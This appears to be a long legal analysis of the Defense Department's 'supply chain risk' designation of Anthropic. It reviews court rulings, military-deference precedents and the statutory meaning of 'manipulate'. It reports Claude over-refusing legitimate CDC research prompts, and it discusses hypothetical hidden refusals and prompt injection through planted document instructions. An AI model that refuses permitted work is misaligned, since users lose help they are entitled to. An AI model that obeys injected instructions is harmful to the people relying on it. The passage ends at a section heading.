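The D.C. Circuit's April 8 order deferred only on the remedy. Anthropic had asked for a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion while the judges considered whether it was legal. Courts decide such requests by asking how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and whether a stay would hurt the other side or the public. The D.C. Circuit said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which it had found little precedent. It set the merits aside and decided the request entirely on the balance of harms.

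The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. But they gave reasons to think the harm was limited. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told employees that the dispute had made the company popular and that it was "#2 in the App store". Anthropic had not shown that the exclusion was discouraging it from speaking during the case, so the judges treated its constitutional injuries as mainly financial too.

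Against this, the judges weighed the burden of forcing the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. They noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for updates to a model with built-in safeguards, that the two had recently disagreed about Claude's use in military operations, and that Amodei had called some of the Department's statements lies. They also said they do not lightly override the Department on national security, citing *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld the President's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

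The judges did not estimate how likely Claude was to fail in this reasoning. They did not need to, because they treated the loss of control over the choice of supplier as a harm in itself. That is a respectable view of what military command requires, but the April order is therefore poor evidence that Claude was dangerous.

It also depends on the premise that a stay would have kept the Department tied to Anthropic. Judge Lin's preliminary injunction against the parallel designation had left the Department free to switch suppliers by other lawful means. The government later argued in California that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That may be true, but Michael did not mention this in his memorandum.

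Judge Lin of the Northern District of California weighed the harms to each side for the final time in August. Because she had already decided that the government had acted illegally, she could count the continuing violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable harm, regardless of financial loss. Anthropic also had unrebutted evidence that it stood to lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Department. The court found "no evidence" that the government's measures would avert "any specific articulable risk to national security", and the government would still be able to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

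The government asked Judge Lin to at least leave the designation in force while the Department corrected its mistakes. Courts sometimes do this when striking down a decision would cause serious disruption. The Ninth Circuit once left a flawed environmental decision in place because removing it might have caused regional blackouts. Judge Lin found that the government had shown no comparable danger.

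The two balances differ partly because the courts were deciding different things. The D.C. Circuit was ruling at an early stage on what should happen for a few months to an exclusion limited to the Department's own work. Judge Lin was issuing a final order on much broader measures. The judges also disagreed about how much the government has to show. In April, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Department's statement that it no longer wanted to depend on this supplier during a war. In August, Judge Lin wanted the government to show what would go wrong if the Department did depend on it.

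In its April order, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address in their briefs whether Anthropic could affect the functioning of its models before or after delivering them to the Department, and if so, how.

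## Earlier military predictions that courts accepted or tested

The closest precedent for the Department's prediction about Claude is the Navy's warning about safety limits on sonar, which were meant to protect whales. In 2007 and 2008, Navy officers told federal judges that the limits would force crews to switch off sonar at the wrong moments and send them to sea badly trained. Five U.S. Supreme Court justices accepted the warning in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), but nobody has since established whether it was right.

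### Sonar off southern California

Active sonar sends pulses of sound through the water and picks up the echoes. It is the only reliable way to track modern diesel-electric submarines, which run almost silently. The Navy does not deploy a group of warships until the group has shown that it can find these submarines. The Navy practiced off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because the Navy had started a series of 14 exercises without preparing a full environmental impact statement.

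The Navy already required crews to reduce the sonar's power when they saw a marine mammal within 1,000 yards, reduce it further at 500, and turn it off at 200. A trial judge in Los Angeles added six restrictions, and the Navy challenged two of them in the Supreme Court. One required ships to turn the sonar off whenever someone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards. The other required a 75 percent cut in power during "surface ducting", when layers of water at different temperatures trap sound near the surface and a submarine can hide below.

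Several senior officers said in sworn declarations that these rules would spoil the training. Admiral Gary Roughead, the Navy's top officer, wrote that a scenario can take days to develop, so a single shutdown can waste several days of an exercise that lasts less than two weeks. Rear Admiral John Bird, an expert in submarine warfare, wrote that commanders would lose track of the battle as the sonar stopped and started. He thought the power cut amounted to a ban on training in surface ducting, conditions that submarine crews learn to exploit.

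The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had compared these warnings with the record of earlier exercises. In eight of them, ships had shut down their sonar 27 times, sometimes for animals well outside the 200-yard limit. The Navy had also certified groups that never trained in surface ducting. The appeals judges concluded that the Navy could operate under both rules and called its fears "speculative".

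Admiral Samuel Locklear, who commanded the Third Fleet, responded to the figure of 27 by writing that the early shutdowns were voluntary and likely came at tactically unimportant times. He added that a captain tracking a submarine would keep the sonar on until the law required turning it off. This is a good point, and it applies to Claude too, because when a tool stops can matter more than how often. But Locklear wrote only that the timing was likely unimportant, while Chief Justice John Roberts concluded for the majority that the shutdowns had come only at unimportant times. The Navy's reports on its exercises might have settled the question, but none of the justices mentions anyone checking them.

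Roberts faulted the lower courts for failing to defer to the officers' "specific, predictive judgments". He reasoned that a new restriction is almost always untested, so judges should not dismiss a warning about it as speculative, and the Navy did not have to wait until its training had failed. He was stricter with the NRDC because it was seeking an injunction, and he required it to show that harm to its members' interests was likely, not just possible. He added that military interests do not always prevail, but he did not find this case close.

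Justice Stephen Breyer, joined on this point by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that the two rules could not stand, but he relied less on the officers' rank than on flaws in the trial judge's reasoning. She had weighed the Navy's interests in one long sentence, which she repeated almost word for word in her second order, and had never explained why the declarations were wrong. He might have accepted the rules if she had answered them properly.

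Breyer also wanted to keep a compromise that the Ninth Circuit had imposed in February 2008. It preserved the 2,200-yard shutdown except at a "critical point in the exercise", when ships only had to reduce power according to the animal's distance. The Navy had trained under the compromise for more than eight months when the Supreme Court ruled. This was the closest thing to a test of the officers' prediction, but none of the opinions describes how the crews performed. The majority refused to keep the compromise, reasoning that no one had examined its conditions.

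Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice David Souter, dissented. She noted that the trial judge had toured a destroyer to learn how sonar training worked, and she considered the restrictions manageable. The Navy's own assessment had predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and about 170,000 disturbances of their behavior. Most of her opinion was about the missing environmental statement, and she said little about the officers' main claim, that a shutdown would ruin an exercise.

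Later events did not show whether that claim was correct. The Navy finished the exercises, and its next permit for the area kept the 200-yard limit. In 2015 it settled a different lawsuit by agreeing to restrict its use of sonar and explosives in some whale habitats off California and Hawaii for about three years. The Navy could evidently train under some additional limits, but these restricted where it trained, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a 2,200-yard shutdown.

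In 2013 Stacy DeRuiter and colleagues reported in *Biology Letters* that two tagged Cuvier's beaked whales off southern California stopped feeding and swam away when the researchers played simulated sonar to them. The study found disturbance rather than injury, and in only two animals. Still, it made the Navy's record of 40 years without a documented injury less reassuring, because few people would notice if a deep-diving whale had gone hungry.

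*Winter* helps the Department most on how a judge should treat a warning about an untested limit. It helps less on the evidence, because the admirals had run these exercises, knew exactly what would trigger a shutdown, and described what would follow, while Emil Michael's memorandum on Claude was not testimony from people who had used the model in operations. The Navy could also remove the danger it described by eliminating the two rules, whereas the Department could still face refusals after replacing Claude.

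### A skullcap and military discipline

Roberts took his language about deference from *Goldman v. Weinberger* (1986). Simcha Goldman, an Orthodox rabbi and Air Force psychologist, had worn a yarmulke at his clinic for more than three years when he testified for the defense at a court-martial and the opposing lawyer complained. Air Force rules prohibited headgear indoors. The service predicted that religious exceptions would weaken the discipline and sense of unity that uniforms help create. It relied on its officers' professional judgement and offered no supporting study or incident, and Goldman's expert disagreed with the prediction.

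The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the Air Force. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the views of expert witnesses were "quite beside the point", because military officials decide what dress rules the military needs. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have made the government show that an exception for Goldman would do substantial harm.

The sentence that Roberts later quoted from *Goldman* called for deference on the "relative importance of a particular military interest", which here means how much discipline or sonar training matters. Whether a yarmulke weakens discipline, or a sonar shutdown ruins an exercise, is a separate question about cause and effect. In both cases the Court gave officers much the same deference on the two questions. A judge who did the same in a case about Claude could go from the fact that reliable software matters to the conclusion that Claude is unreliable.

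Congress overrode the result in 1987 with a law that lets service members wear neat and conservative religious clothing unless it interferes with their duties. The Army went further in 2017 and let brigade commanders approve turbans, beards and hijabs. The services do not appear to have measured discipline before and after these changes, so the main evidence against the Air Force's prediction is that the Air Force has not had to bring back the old rule.

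The D.C. Circuit examined a similar prediction in *Singh v. Berger* (2022). The Marine Corps argued that Sikh recruits who kept their beards in boot camp would undermine its effort to strip away individuality and build a team. But the Corps already excused men with a skin condition from shaving, and the other services accepted bearded Sikhs. The court ordered a preliminary injunction for two of the three recruits. It could require more proof than the Supreme Court had in *Goldman* because a 1993 religious freedom law requires the government to justify burdens on religious practice.

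### Gay service members and unit cohesion

In 1993 Congress wrote into law the military's prediction that people likely to engage in homosexual acts would create an unacceptable risk to morale, discipline and unit cohesion. Under the policy that became known as "don't ask, don't tell", gay men and lesbians could serve only if they kept their orientation secret. Commanders had told Congress that openness would damage the trust that units depend on. RAND, a research institute that studied the question for the Pentagon that year, was less worried. Its researchers found that a unit's performance depends more on shared commitment to the task than on whether its members like each other.

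Federal appeals courts upheld the law in 1996, 1998 and 2008, deferring heavily to Congress and the military. In the 2008 case of Margaret Witt, an Air Force flight nurse, the Ninth Circuit instead required the government to show that discharging her in particular would help her unit. At the trial in 2010, members of her squadron testified, and the judge found that losing her had hurt morale. The trial tested the prediction for only one officer and one squadron.

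The Pentagon carried out a much larger review the same year. A working group led by Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's top lawyer, and General Carter Ham sent a survey to about 400,000 service members and received some 115,000 replies. The group also surveyed military spouses, held meetings at bases and commissioned an updated study from RAND. It asked service members what they expected if the ban ended, and what had happened in any unit where they had served with someone they believed to be gay.

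About 30 percent of respondents expected repeal to harm their unit's ability to work together. The figure was 48 percent in Army combat units and 58 percent in Marine combat units. Among respondents who thought they had served with a gay colleague, 92 percent described their unit's ability to work together as very good, good, or neither good nor poor. That figure was 89 percent in Army combat units and 84 percent in Marine combat units. Combat troops were far more pessimistic than others about repeal, but they reported nearly the same experience.

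Johnson and Ham concluded that repeal posed a low risk to military effectiveness if the services prepared for it. Their survey was limited because only 28 percent of the service members surveyed replied, they gave opinions rather than measurements of performance, and their gay colleagues had been serving under a rule that punished openness. General James Amos, the Marine Corps commandant, still opposed repeal in December 2010 and warned that distraction in combat could lead to Marines' deaths.

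The ban ended in September 2011. Two months later Amos said he was pleased with how the change had gone. A year after repeal, Aaron Belkin and colleagues published the study *One Year Out* through the Palm Center, a research institute that had long criticized the ban. They contacted several hundred of the retired generals and admirals who had predicted that repeal would break the volunteer force, interviewed serving troops and outside experts, observed units, and compared surveys from before and after the change. They found no overall harm to readiness, cohesion, recruitment or retention, though morale fell for some individuals and rose for others. They could verify only two resignations over repeal, both by chaplains.

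One year is a short time, and the Palm Center had a position to defend, although several of the study's authors taught at military academies. Britain had a similar experience. It lifted its ban in 2000, after the European Court of Human Rights found too little concrete evidence that doing so would damage fighting power as predicted. The defense ministry later reported no noticeable effect. Of the predictions that American courts accepted in these cases, this one has the most evidence against it.

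### When judges read the file

Judges have deferred less when the Department based a company's security label on a document the judges could read themselves. These labels mostly depend on what a company is rather than what it will do, so judges can check them without making predictions.

In January 2021 the Department of Defense listed Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which barred Americans from investing in it. The decision rested on a two-page memorandum that misquoted the statute and cited two facts: Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and its chief executive had won a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia acknowledged that national security cases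 call for heightened deference but still blocked the listing. Every phone maker was investing in those technologies, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a chili sauce. The Department agreed in May 2021 to drop the listing.

Luokung, a Chinese software company, won a similar injunction from Contreras on May 5. The Department had first listed it under a misspelled name, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). Luokung dropped its suit in June after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again (Law360, *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2021). Neither case reached a full judgment on whether the company was dangerous.

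Contreras had read "affiliated" to mean common ownership or control. In 2024 Congress added a broader definition, a "close formal or informal association", to the newer law that governs the Department's list of Chinese military companies. The Department can now list companies based on looser connections, but it still has to describe those connections correctly.

In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed the Department's listing of WuXi AppTec as a Chinese military company. WuXi helps drug makers develop and manufacture medicines. Boasberg blocked the listing on August 7 after reading the sources behind it. The Department had written that a state-owned company's investment fund owned 5.32 percent of WuXi, but in fact WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. By WuXi's calculation,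 the fund held about 0.001 percent of the company. The Department had also treated laboratory work on drug studies as a partnership with Chinese universities. Boasberg pointed out that the same reasoning could make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company. He called review in this area "extremely deferential", but that deference does not extend to factual errors such as a misread percentage.

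The Department did better against DJI, the drone maker. Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the D.C. Circuit on August 14 in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, concluded that the Department could reasonably infer that DJI received Chinese state aid. A news article had reported that companies with a certain official status enjoy subsidies and tax breaks, and DJI had that status. The court accepted the inference over DJI's objection that being eligible for benefits is not the same as receiving them. It did not uphold a second finding, that DJI contributes to China's defense industry, because the Department had blacked out its entire explanation in the public record. The trial judge had relied on arguments from the Department's lawyers instead, so the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the judge to read the classified explanation.

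Four days later the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Judge Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Constitution required the Department to show Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it reply before the listing decision became final. The appeals court did not review the trial court's 2025 finding that there was enough evidence for the listing.

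The Department had defended its silence by predicting that a company with advance notice might hide its links to the Chinese government by moving assets or concealing its owners. When the court asked how this would apply to Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list and so had long known of the Department's interest, the Department had no specific answer. It also argued that a reply from Hesai would have changed nothing, but the judges would not assume this about evidence that Hesai had never been able to answer. They still left the listing in place while the Department corrected its procedure, because of the national security interests involved.

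These companies could check more of the Department's claims than Anthropic could. A judge can compare a percentage with its source, but Michael's prediction that Anthropic might tamper with Claude had no such source. A short record can be safer for the Department when it makes a prediction than when it states a fact, because a judge has less written material in which to find errors. The main protection against this is the rule in *State Farm* that an agency must explain its reasoning, which Contreras applied in Xiaomi's case.

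### Why the record of past predictions is so short

Later experience has tested two of these predictions, about religious dress and gay service members, and the harm did not appear on any scale that people noticed. These cases are still weak evidence that military officials generally exaggerate, because they are not a random sample. People sue over a military rule when they think its justification is weak, and companies sue over a label when they think they can win.

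The cases people remember are also a skewed sample. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the Army's judgement that it could not quickly separate loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans on the West Coast, and upheld their exclusion from the region. In the early 1980s, researchers found documents showing that government lawyers had known of official reports contradicting the Army's claims of spying, and a federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983. The case is famous because the government was so badly wrong, and people would probably not remember an officer who correctly warned that some rule would ruin an exercise.

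The two failed predictions were also about how people would treat each other. Soldiers can get used to a colleague, and their commanders can order them to behave, but a user's rank will not make a model comply with a request it refuses. The sonar case is a better comparison because it concerned equipment that would stop working under certain conditions, but nobody tested that prediction.

When a court accepts a military prediction, it often removes the chance to test it. If the Navy never has to use a 2,200-yard shutdown zone, its exercises can't show whether crews could have coped with one. The effect of openly gay troops on cohesion could be observed only because Congress ended the ban that courts had upheld. Operations that the Department conducts without Claude will not show how often the model would have refused an order.

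## Whether a safety constraint is a "supply chain risk" in law

A court could accept all of the Department's predictions about Claude and still rule against the Department. Sections 3252 and 4713 let an agency exclude a supplier only to reduce a "supply chain risk", and a model that refuses orders might be dangerous without meeting the definition of that phrase. Congress defined it in 2010 for section 3252 and again in 2018 for section 4713. The 2018 definition closely follows the 2010 one, evidently because its drafters worked from the earlier text, so the words they changed deserve attention.

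### The two definitions

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do it | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance | An information technology product, at any stage from design to retirement |
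| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the product or the information on it |

Both definitions include design and manufacture, so a supplier can create the risk at those stages even if it has no access to the product afterward. The person who poses the danger need not be the supplier under either definition.

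The two changes that matter most for Anthropic are from "adversary" to "any person" and from "subvert" to "manipulate". "Any person" includes a supplier with good intentions. "Manipulate" can describe an innocent act, such as a physiotherapist manipulating a stiff shoulder, while "subvert" almost never does.

### Why the California court looked for covert acts

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that section 3252 is directed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a company's public position on contract terms. She saw no relation between the conduct Congress had described and Anthropic's bargaining position, which Michael had called an "operational veto".

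Judge Lin also considered Congress's concerns in 2010, when a Senate report warned that suppliers in a globalized technology industry might introduce "counterfeit or malicious code" into military networks. The Department's 2012 instructions similarly described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Congress had also let the Secretary skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor, which she thought made sense for foreign saboteurs, who generally lack due process rights.

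The government's lawyers had a better argument than the one in Michael's memorandum. They said Anthropic's hostile public statements were a sign that it might turn to sabotage. On that view, the contract dispute was evidence of a risk rather than the risk itself. Judge Lin did not deny that a saboteur would meet the definition, but she called the step from stubborn bargaining to sabotaging software an "inferential leap". She reasoned that if asking awkward questions could make a vendor an adversary, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant.

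The definition does not use the word "covert", and sabotage can be open, as when a worker smashes a loom in front of the foreman. Judge Lin inferred a secrecy requirement from the verbs and the history. Her result would probably stand without that inference, because a company that announces its terms and keeps to them has not sabotaged or subverted anything.

### How the majority fitted open restrictions into section 4713

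Anthropic made a similar argument about section 4713 in March, when it told the D.C. Circuit that Congress had written the definition to guard against "hostile nation states and other bad actors", not an American company without ties to foreign adversaries. Judges Katsas and Rao rejected this argument. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, criticized their reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by Burke Kappler, one of its lawyers. According to the article, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

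With those meanings, Anthropic's restrictions easily fit the definition. The company skillfully controls Claude's design by training it to decline some tasks, which denies those tasks to users who ask for them. Anthropic will presumably train the next version in a similar way, so there is a risk that it "may" do this again. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", Bot Mutiny reported, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

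The majority responded similarly to Anthropic's statement that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The judges wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version and that the Department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Because the definition includes design, a restriction that Anthropic builds in before delivery is enough to meet it, whatever access the company has afterwards.

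The procedure in section 4713 gives the majority some support. An agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its response, and the supplier can petition a court. Those rights seem designed more for legitimate businesses than for spies. But companies that the government suspects of working for a foreign state use such rights too. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, was challenging a federal ban in court the year Congress passed the law.

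The majority's reading fits Claude's training better than it fits Anthropic's usage policy, which does not change the product's design. But in its First Amendment analysis, the majority wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" and that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

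These two parts of the opinion are compatible if Anthropic's refusal to sign indicated how it would train later models. That is a reasonable inference, since a company that insists on a limit in its contract may also build it into its software. But it is still an inference, and the majority's theory is much stronger for restrictions Anthropic has trained into Claude than for the two prohibitions in dispute.

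### Judge Henderson's answer

Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute's list, Judge Henderson concluded that it refers to conduct of the same kind. She also drew on the legislative history. In the passages that CCIA quotes, she described the law's targets as "nefarious actors" and the conduct it covers as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On this reading, a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes is outside the definition. Because she found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated the First Amendment.

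Judges often use the specific items in a list to limit a general one at the end. The Supreme Court did so in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, when it held that a law against destroying documents or "otherwise" obstructing an official proceeding did not cover every kind of obstruction. Judge Katsas had argued for a narrow reading when the case was before the D.C. Circuit. *Fischer* does not settle the meaning of section 4713, partly because courts are especially wary of stretching criminal statutes, but it makes Judge Henderson's method hard to dismiss.

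The word "maliciously" supports arguments on both sides. Congress attached it to "introduce unwanted function" and not to "manipulate", which suggests that a person can manipulate a product without malice. But if all skillful control counts as manipulation, "maliciously" is redundant, because someone who innocently adds an unwanted function to a product has also controlled its design and would fall within the definition anyway. The second argument seems stronger, because courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant.

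The change from "adversary" to "any person" helps the majority less than it seems to. Congress may have wanted to include criminals and disgruntled employees, who can do great damage without being adversaries of the United States. The phrase widens the group of people who can pose the risk but doesn't specify what they must do to pose it. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" is harder for Judge Henderson to explain, because Congress had a plainly hostile verb available and chose one that can be neutral.

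The difference in wording can explain why the two courts reached different results. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under what it considered a narrower definition. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had pressed the same distinction after it lost in California, telling the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions". But the wording cannot explain the split within the D.C. Circuit, because Judge Henderson had the same text as her colleagues and still reached a position close to Judge Lin's. She and her colleagues disagreed about how to interpret that text, and mostly about the meaning of one verb.

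### Four hard cases

No court has ruled on the following products. The answers about whether each product would present a supply chain risk are inferences from each judge's reasoning.

| Product | Majority on section 4713 | Judge Henderson on section 4713 | Judge Lin on section 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose vendor publishes its refusal policy | Yes | No | No |
| A model whose vendor hides its refusal policy | Yes | Yes, if the vendor means to undermine the customer | Yes, if the vendor also counts as an adversary |
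| A computer with a safety cut-out | Yes, if the dictionary meanings apply literally | No | No |
| A model that is merely unreliable | Probably not | No | No |

A company might sell the Army software that reads satellite photographs but will not pick out individual people. If the company discloses this restriction in the manual, the Army can use a different tool for that job. If the company keeps it secret and makes the software report that a road is empty when people are on it, soldiers may drive into an ambush. On Judge Henderson's reading, only the second case presents a supply chain risk, and most customers would also distinguish the two. On the majority's reading, both do, so a vendor gains no legal protection by disclosing the restriction.

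Her reading is hard to apply to a vendor that hides a restriction only to avoid bad publicity. The vendor has deceived the Army but may not have meant to subvert anything. An agency would have to work out the motives of people who were already concealing what they had done, whereas the majority's reading lets the agency act on the hidden restriction alone.

Claude is an awkward case because Anthropic publishes its principles, but nobody can predict every refusal from them. Publishing a principle makes little difference to a commander who gets an unexpected refusal based on it. This is a good practical argument for counting some openly disclosed restrictions as supply chain risks, although unpredictability is different from deception.

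Many computer processors shut down when they overheat. An engineer chose the temperature limit, and the shutdown can deny a user the machine when the work is heaviest. Read literally, the majority's dictionary definitions would mean that the chip maker has manipulated the design to deny its function. The military already handles this problem in some of its electronics with a "battle short" switch, which lets a crew override safety cut-outs in combat. A manufacturer that openly refused to fit one would be in much the same position as Anthropic.

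Government lawyers would object to comparing Claude with a chip. At a hearing in California, they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). An engineer can measure the temperature at which a chip shuts down, but there is no single number for when Claude refuses. This difference is a reason to think Claude poses a larger risk, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether an openly declared limit is manipulation.

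A merely unreliable model may be the most dangerous of the four. Suppose it misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred because its makers don't know how to train it better. Nobody skillfully arranged those errors, so even the majority's meaning of "manipulate" does not seem to include them. But a model that deliberately refuses one lawful request in 10,000 would meet the definition. The definition is a poor measure of operational failure because it depends on how a fault arose, not how often it occurs.

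Deliberate training can cause over-refusals that no one intended. For example, Anthropic might train Claude to be careful with private information and find that it has also become too careful with enemy radio traffic. Whether Anthropic has then manipulated Claude "so as to" deny its use depends on whether that phrase refers to a purpose or only to a result. The majority treated motive as irrelevant, which suggests that a result is enough. But a company can act deliberately without a bad motive, so the phrase may still require a purpose.

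An unreliable model could also qualify because outsiders might manipulate it. Attackers can sometimes trick a model into misbehaving by hiding instructions in a document it reads. A foreign intelligence service that did this would be both "any person" and "an adversary", and would be acting covertly, so all three readings would cover the danger. But this would justify caution about language models in general, not about Claude in particular.

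### Does the majority's reading have a stopping point?

Almost every software company decides what its product will not do, and many also restrict what customers may do with it. In its rehearing petition, which Bot Mutiny quotes, Anthropic warns that the majority has given this power to the Secretary "(and others) over all contractors". The parenthetical matters because the heads of other agencies can also use section 4713. The head of a civilian department could, in principle, use it against a company that sells payroll software.

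Kappler argues that the decision turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Judge Henderson made the same point, writing that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She also objected that the majority had made the word "risk" almost irrelevant, because if enforcing a restriction is itself manipulation, a contractor that openly says it will enforce one poses "not only a risk but a certainty".

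One objection, based on congressional purpose, is that lawmakers had a different danger in mind when they passed the 2018 law. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier argues that hearings, committee reports and floor statements can be useful evidence of what a statute means, though he accepts that they cannot settle it. He adds that justices across the Supreme Court's spectrum have recently looked beyond the text. Events at the time support him. In the year or so before it passed the law, Congress had restricted federal use of Kaspersky's software and of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It feared that foreign governments would exploit these products, not that suppliers would openly state their limits.

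Congress's purpose alone cannot refute the majority's reading, because laws often cover more than the problem that prompted them. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a ban on sex discrimination at work covered harassment between men, although this was not Congress's main concern. If the text of section 4713 clearly included open restrictions, judges would have to apply it to them even if nobody in Congress had thought of them. But the word "manipulate" is not that clear, so Frazier's evidence matters.

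The best reply to the charge of unlimited power is that section 4713 has limits besides the definition. As the D.C. Circuit explained, an agency head must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. No honest official could find that a limit on user accounts in payroll software threatened national security. The supplier can respond and go to court, and the First Amendment still prohibits the government from punishing it for its opinions. A supplier that loses under section 4713 can still sell to everyone outside the government's supply chain.

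The second part of the reply is that if the law required proof of hostility or deceit, the Department could not use section 4713 against a well-meaning supplier whose restrictions might leave a unit without help in a firefight. The Department could still stop buying from the company directly, but a broad definition also lets it remove the product from everything contractors build for it.

These limits are real, but most of them depend on the judgement of the Secretary, the official who wants to exclude the supplier. CCIA notes that the majority called for "more deference" on questions involving assessments of national security. A broad definition therefore leaves judges fewer questions to answer independently.

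A narrower reading of "manipulate" could keep much of what the majority wanted. The word could mean controlling a product in a way the customer has not agreed to. An agency would not have to prove a bad motive. Hidden restrictions and unauthorized changes would count as manipulation, but limits the customer knowingly accepted would not. This reading would help Anthropic defend its two prohibitions, which were in the usage policy from the start. It would be less decisive for the model's refusals, because a court would have to decide whether a customer who accepts general principles has also agreed to refusals that nobody could foresee.

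## The evidence on refusals, a disputed operation and the company's access to its model

Anthropic itself says that it restricts Claude, so the Department had to support only the further claim that the restrictions, or the people who wrote them, endangered military work. It relied on some refusals at a public health agency, an executive's question about a raid, Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, and a theory about what Anthropic could do to its software.

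### Refusals at a health agency

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using Anthropic's commercial model, not Claude Gov. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the California court in a declaration that the company "worked promptly" with the government and outside partners once it learned of the problem. In an email during the contract talks, Anthropic told the Department that the issue was "now almost resolved". Michael discussed the incident in both his declarations, and the government's lawyers raised it repeatedly.

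The two courts used these undisputed facts differently. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with the repair. She also treated as undisputed Ramasamy's statement that, outside the talks over usage restrictions, government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

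The D.C. Circuit majority counted Claude's refusals in the Department's favor. Judges Katsas and Rao wrote in their opinion's opening summary that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. The summary does not identify the users, the tasks or the version of Claude.

The CDC incident is the only one that Judge Lin identified in the record. The phrase "more than one occasion" could refer to the CDC alone, since Claude refused several of its prompts, or it could include other agencies. Judge Lin's order contains no example of a refusal by Claude Gov, which would be much better evidence than a refusal by the commercial model because Claude Gov is the version that the military used.

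Neither side's account, as she relates it, includes the prompts that Claude refused. The CDC studies dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic blocks help with biological weapons, so legitimate research questions may have looked like dangerous ones. It is also unclear whether the model refused or a runtime safeguard blocked its answers. If a safeguard blocked them, the same thing could not have happened on Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block anything. If the model refused because of its training, the military version might have a similar tendency, although Anthropic trained it differently.

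The incident still gives the Department some support. Anthropic did not foresee that its restrictions would obstruct a legitimate government user, and fixing the problem took time. A CDC scientist can probably wait while a vendor adjusts the settings, but an officer planning a raid for that night cannot. Judge Lin's points about malice and customer satisfaction are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic is a saboteur. They do much less to address the fear of over-refusal, because a well-meant restriction can stop a task as completely as a hostile one.

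The Department had been using Claude Gov for almost a year when Hegseth signed the designations, so Michael could have asked military users about their experience when making the case against Anthropic. Instead, he cited a civilian agency's trouble with a different version of the model. This does not prove that Claude Gov never refused a lawful military request, because users may not have reported refusals, or the Department may not have collected the reports. But if refusals had been common, he would probably have had a military example to cite.

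### A question about a raid

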